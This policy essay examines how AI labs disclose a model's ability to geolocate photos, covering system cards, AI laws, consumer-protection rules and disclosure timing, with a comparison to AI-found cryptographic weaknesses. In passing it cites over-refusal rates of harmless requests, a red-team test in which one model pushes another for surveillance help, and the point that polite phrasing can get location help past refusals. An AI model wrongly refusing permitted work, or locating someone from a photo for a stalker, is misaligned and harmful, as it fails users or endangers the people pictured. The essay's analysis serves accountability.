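Labs often disclose only one of three things about a capability: that it exists, how well it works, or what they have done about it. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 at a US intelligence conference in 2025, it disclosed that the model could work out where photos were taken but gave no success rate. For GPT-4V, OpenAI reported a 98% refusal rate for requests to identify faces, which measures its response to the capability but not how well the model could recognise people.

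Different people also need different information. A women's refuge needs to know that the ability exists and roughly how well it works. A regulator needs the measurements and the safeguards' failure rate, and other labs need to know what misuse looks like. Hardly anyone outside the lab needs the exact instructions that got the best results.

### What system cards measure

System cards are the natural place for this information, but on privacy they mostly report whether a model is willing to help, and rarely how much it could do.

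OpenAI's system card for o3 reports tests of naming people from their faces, but not of working out where a photo was taken. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a language model grade replies to forbidden requests and reported the share that did not break its policies. In the personal data category, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly below o3. This kind of test covers only requests that OpenAI already forbids, so it can't measure how well the model does something OpenAI allows, such as identifying the beach in a photo.

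Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro is much shorter. It gives only one figure for the safety of replies to images, the change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and does not separate faces from places.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Its contents list includes tests of protein design and computer use, but none of naming people or locating photos. The closest test is a set of conversations about tracking and surveillance, in which another Claude model plays a user who tries to get the tested model to help. Anthropic reports that without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model), Mythos 5.1 handled these conversations worse than Mythos 5. The instructions in Anthropic's own app improved its handling of harmful requests, but developers who build on the bare model don't get those instructions and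 would have to write their own.

Anthropic says in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it updated the surveillance conversations in its test to keep up with new threats. But a model can refuse every openly sinister request in such a test and still tell a stalker where a photo comes from if the stalker asks politely.

The launch summaries of late 2026 put other dangers first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra begins with hacking, which had reached the "Critical" level of the company's framework. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and lists vision among the improvements. Anthropic had attributed earlier gains in geolocation partly to better vision, so the new improvement in vision was a good reason to measure geolocation again.

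The cards do show how labs could report on privacy, because they already do most of what is needed for other risks:

- **Both kinds of error.** The bare Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.7% of harmful requests, and the version in Anthropic's app did so for 99.5%. They wrongly refused 0% and 0.34% of harmless requests.
- **Where an ability came from.** Anthropic wrote that any hacking skill in Sonnet 5 probably came from its general capabilities "rather than targeted training". Outsiders need such statements to tell whether an ability is untargeted.
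- **How much the model helps people.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. That is only their own opinion, but Anthropic has published nothing comparable for geolocation.
- **Corrections.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

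Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards in detail, also complains that Anthropic reports rising biology scores without making clear what score would cross its next threshold. A geolocation score published without a threshold would have the same weakness.

### Anthropic's September post as a model

Anthropic's post of 10 September 2026 appears to be the fullest disclosure by any lab about photo geolocation. It states that the models can geolocate photos, gives the distance errors, explains how the researchers chose the photos, and notes that they had no human results on the same photos. A separate threat report covers real misuse.

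Anthropic also explained why it had not tested further. It suspected that its models would locate people from their posts more accurately with fewer restrictions, but wanted "to be cautious about if and how to further probe this". Readers at least know that the published scores probably understate what the models can do.

Anthropic's disclosure was poorly timed. It published the system card for Mythos Preview, the earliest Claude model in the test, on 7 April, 156 days before the post. Only approved organisations could use that model, so the delay exposed few people. The delay for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is more troubling. Fable 5 launched on 9 June with extra safeguards that covered hacking and biology, so the public had roughly Mythos 5's skill with photos for more than two months, even allowing for the June shutdown, before Anthropic disclosed how strong that skill was.

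These dates don't show that Anthropic delayed publishing its results, because it may have run the tests only shortly before publishing them. Either way, the effect on someone in hiding is the same. By 10 September Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1, for which the post gives no score.

The post is weakest in describing Anthropic's response to misuse. Its summary discusses misuse for surveillance and conventional weapons, then mentions "new classifiers we have implemented to block such misuse". The conclusion describes only classifiers for weapons development, but introduces them with "for instance", so Anthropic may well have had surveillance classifiers too. But a reader can't tell whether a question about a stranger's photo would trigger one, how many such questions it would miss, or how many innocent ones it would block.

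The threat report also covers misuse better than it covers the response. Anthropic says that in each case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. For hacking groups, it also published technical traces that other defenders can search for. A stalker with one photo leaves no such traces, so other labs would learn more from a description of what the requests looked like.

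### What AI laws require

No law in force obliges a lab to publish a geolocation score. The three main sets of rules on advanced models concentrate on disasters:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary; companies began signing in 2025 |
| Risks covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Closely follows California | Four named risks, plus others that the company identifies |
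| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A privacy capability misses SB 53's threshold in both the scale and the kind of harm. Besides contributing to harm on a large enough scale, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. One stalker who finds one woman falls far below the required scale. Even a foreign government that used a model to find and kill 100 protesters would probably fall outside the definition, because people would have directed the searches and done the killing.

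California's SB 53 requires developers to publish some facts about every new frontier model, including its intended uses and general restrictions. The largest developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. A lab can meet all of these duties without mentioning what its model can do with photos. The same is probably true in New York, where the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and lawmakers then amended it to be close to SB 53.

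The EU is more open to the argument. The code of practice helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic lists it with SB 53 among the rules its compliance framework covers. The code names four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but signatories must also look for other "systemic" risks. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to such things as public safety or fundamental rights.

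A company could reasonably conclude that street-level geolocation qualifies, because privacy is a fundamental right in EU law and a popular chatbot can repeat the same inference for millions of people. It could also conclude the opposite, because older models and human hobbyists can do some of the same work. The code leaves the first judgement to the company. If geolocation does qualify, the company has to assess the risk in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

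Two other European duties have lower thresholds. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-weight models, to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. An app maker whose product accepts users' photos could fairly expect this information to cover geolocation. The GDPR requires a company to write an assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, but not to publish it.

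The code also requires signatories to report a death in which their model was involved within 10 days, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights within 15 days. So a lab might not have to warn the public that its model can find a house, but might have to tell the authorities after someone uses it to find and kill the person living there.

### False claims about safeguards

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. The ban would normally not cover a company's false claim that it has surveillance classifiers, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include surveillance.

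Consumer law is broader. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Everalbum's misleading help pages about face recognition were one reason for the FTC's order against it.

The FTC would have a plausible case if a lab announced a classifier that did not exist, especially if customers had chosen the product for its privacy protections. An exaggerated success rate could also support a case. Materiality would be harder to show, since the person in the photo usually isn't the one choosing the chatbot. Anthropic's wording would be weak grounds for such a case, because nobody has shown that the claim in its summary was false. A vague claim is also safer for a lab than a precise one, which gives labs an incentive to be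 vague. Regulators could reduce that incentive by asking for the evidence behind any safeguard that a lab advertises.

### Whether publicity teaches misuse

Some people will try to locate a stranger only after reading that a chatbot can do it. They would also learn from a ranking of models which one to use, and an open-weight model does well in Anthropic's own comparison. These are real drawbacks to disclosure, and nobody seems to have measured them.

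Keeping quiet about a capability protects people only if users don't discover it themselves. With photo geolocation they do, because people ask "Where is this?" without any bad intent. Users were playing GeoGuessr with o3 within days of its release. The people in the photos never see the question or the answer, so they depend much more on being told, and secrecy keeps these potential victims unaware for longer than it does stalkers.

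The argument against publicity is much stronger for methods. Instructions that raise accuracy, or a recipe for combining a model with other search tools, help searchers but give potential victims little useful information. A breakdown of accuracy by type of scene helps both groups, but the lab should still publish it, because someone deciding whether to post a picture from her balcony needs to know whether balconies are easy to locate.

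### When a fix can come first

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish after a repair or a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The delay is a gamble that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. If independent discoveries arrive at random, and take m months on average, the chance of at least one during a delay of T months is

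1 − e^(−T/m)

If the average is 12 months, a three-month delay carries a risk of about 22%, and a seven-month delay about 44%. That risk is often worth taking when the delay ends with a repair.

Delaying disclosure until there is a fix makes little sense for geolocation, since other people have already discovered the ability and no fix will follow. Anthropic wrote in September that researchers still need to learn whether and how AI can favour defenders in privacy as it has in cybersecurity. A short private warning could still be useful. A few weeks before a release, a lab could tell domestic violence organisations what the new model can do, so that they have advice ready. The lab could use the same weeks to test its own safeguards.

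### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography lies between these cases, since a remedy exists but takes a long time to install. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other is on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

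The next findings did affect some of the cryptography in current use. On 2 December, three US federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed the discoveries to them, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day one of the three, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

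Three days later the labs explained themselves in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". The labs restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates, and did not name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

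Of the four disclosures, the labs revealed that the weaknesses existed and how they had responded, but almost nothing about strength. This is defensible because the remedy doesn't depend on the details. A bank can switch to the new standards without knowing which equation failed, but knowing it would be very useful to an attacker.

Even so, the silence caused problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Owners of bitcoin could not tell whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind its signatures was affected. Outsiders also have to take the word of two companies and the officials they consult that there is no immediate danger. The labs and the government could have avoided some of the confusion by issuing one agreed statement on 2 December.

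Goldwasser (2026) took a similar position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the day before the joint statement, which cites her. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems, but she opposes slowing the research itself. In her view, nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of labs.

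Her argument also implies a limit on how long secrecy is useful. If rivals are likely to make the same discoveries, withholding the details gives people time to switch systems and should end once most people have switched. The labs have given no date for publishing the details. People have nothing to switch to that would protect them from geolocation. They can take precautions, such as cropping a window out of a picture, but they need to know what models can work out from it, so a lab has to be more open about how good its models are at geolocation than Anthropic and OpenAI were in December.

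### How outsiders can report an ability

Users and journalists publicised o3's skill with photos before OpenAI did. A researcher who makes a similar discovery often has no good way to report it. The company's security team may answer that the model is working as intended, and testing may break the terms of service, so the researcher could lose their account.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing three practices from software security. Researchers would report problems in a standard form, with details such as the model version, how to reproduce the problem, its severity and who it affects. Companies would run reporting schemes that accept more than security bugs, and promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone it concerns, since a flaw in one model often appears in others.

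All three would help with untargeted capabilities. The proposal counts a behaviour as a flaw if it violates even an implicit policy, so a researcher could report geolocation even though no rule forbids it. The coordinating centre matters most, because Anthropic's results suggest that geolocation is now a common skill across models. The centre can do less about open-weight models that have already been released.

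SB 53 requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, and California has to provide a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. That channel is for the disasters the law defines, so the state probably wouldn't act on a report about photos.

Outside testers should use photos from people who have agreed, as Bellingcat did with its team's holiday pictures, and leave the most effective instructions out of their reports. A deadline of a few weeks gives the lab time to reply, but a longer one makes little sense when ordinary users can discover the same ability by accident.

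### What an adequate disclosure contains

A lab should publish the main facts on the day it releases a model. If it plans to publish the weights, it should publish those facts beforehand, while outsiders can still object.

| | For everyone | For regulators and vetted testers |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | What the model can infer, in plain words, and whether training aimed at it | The training tasks and data that bear on the ability |
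| Strength | Share of new photos placed within 1 km and 25 km, by type of scene, with and without tools; refusals counted separately | The instructions and tools that gave the best results, and access to a version without refusal training |
| Response | What the lab suppressed, gated or left open; harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked; the score that would change its decision | Ways round the safeguards, until the lab has repaired them |
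| Misuse | The number and kinds of cases found, how the lab looked for them, and what it could not detect | Evidence that would help to identify the people responsible |

When a lab knows that someone has been targeted, it should tell that person directly if it can reach them safely. Since 2021, Apple has warned users when it believes state-sponsored spyware has targeted them. A lab will often have no contact details for the person in a photo, and a careless message could reach the stalker instead, so the lab may have to go through the police or a support organisation.

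The lab should repeat the measurements for each new model and date every correction. The disclosure can be short. For Fable 5, the lab could have told the public in one short paragraph on 9 June that the model often works out where an outdoor photo was taken, that it places nearly a quarter of test photos within 1 km of the true location without tools, and whether any safeguard applies when the photo is of somebody else.
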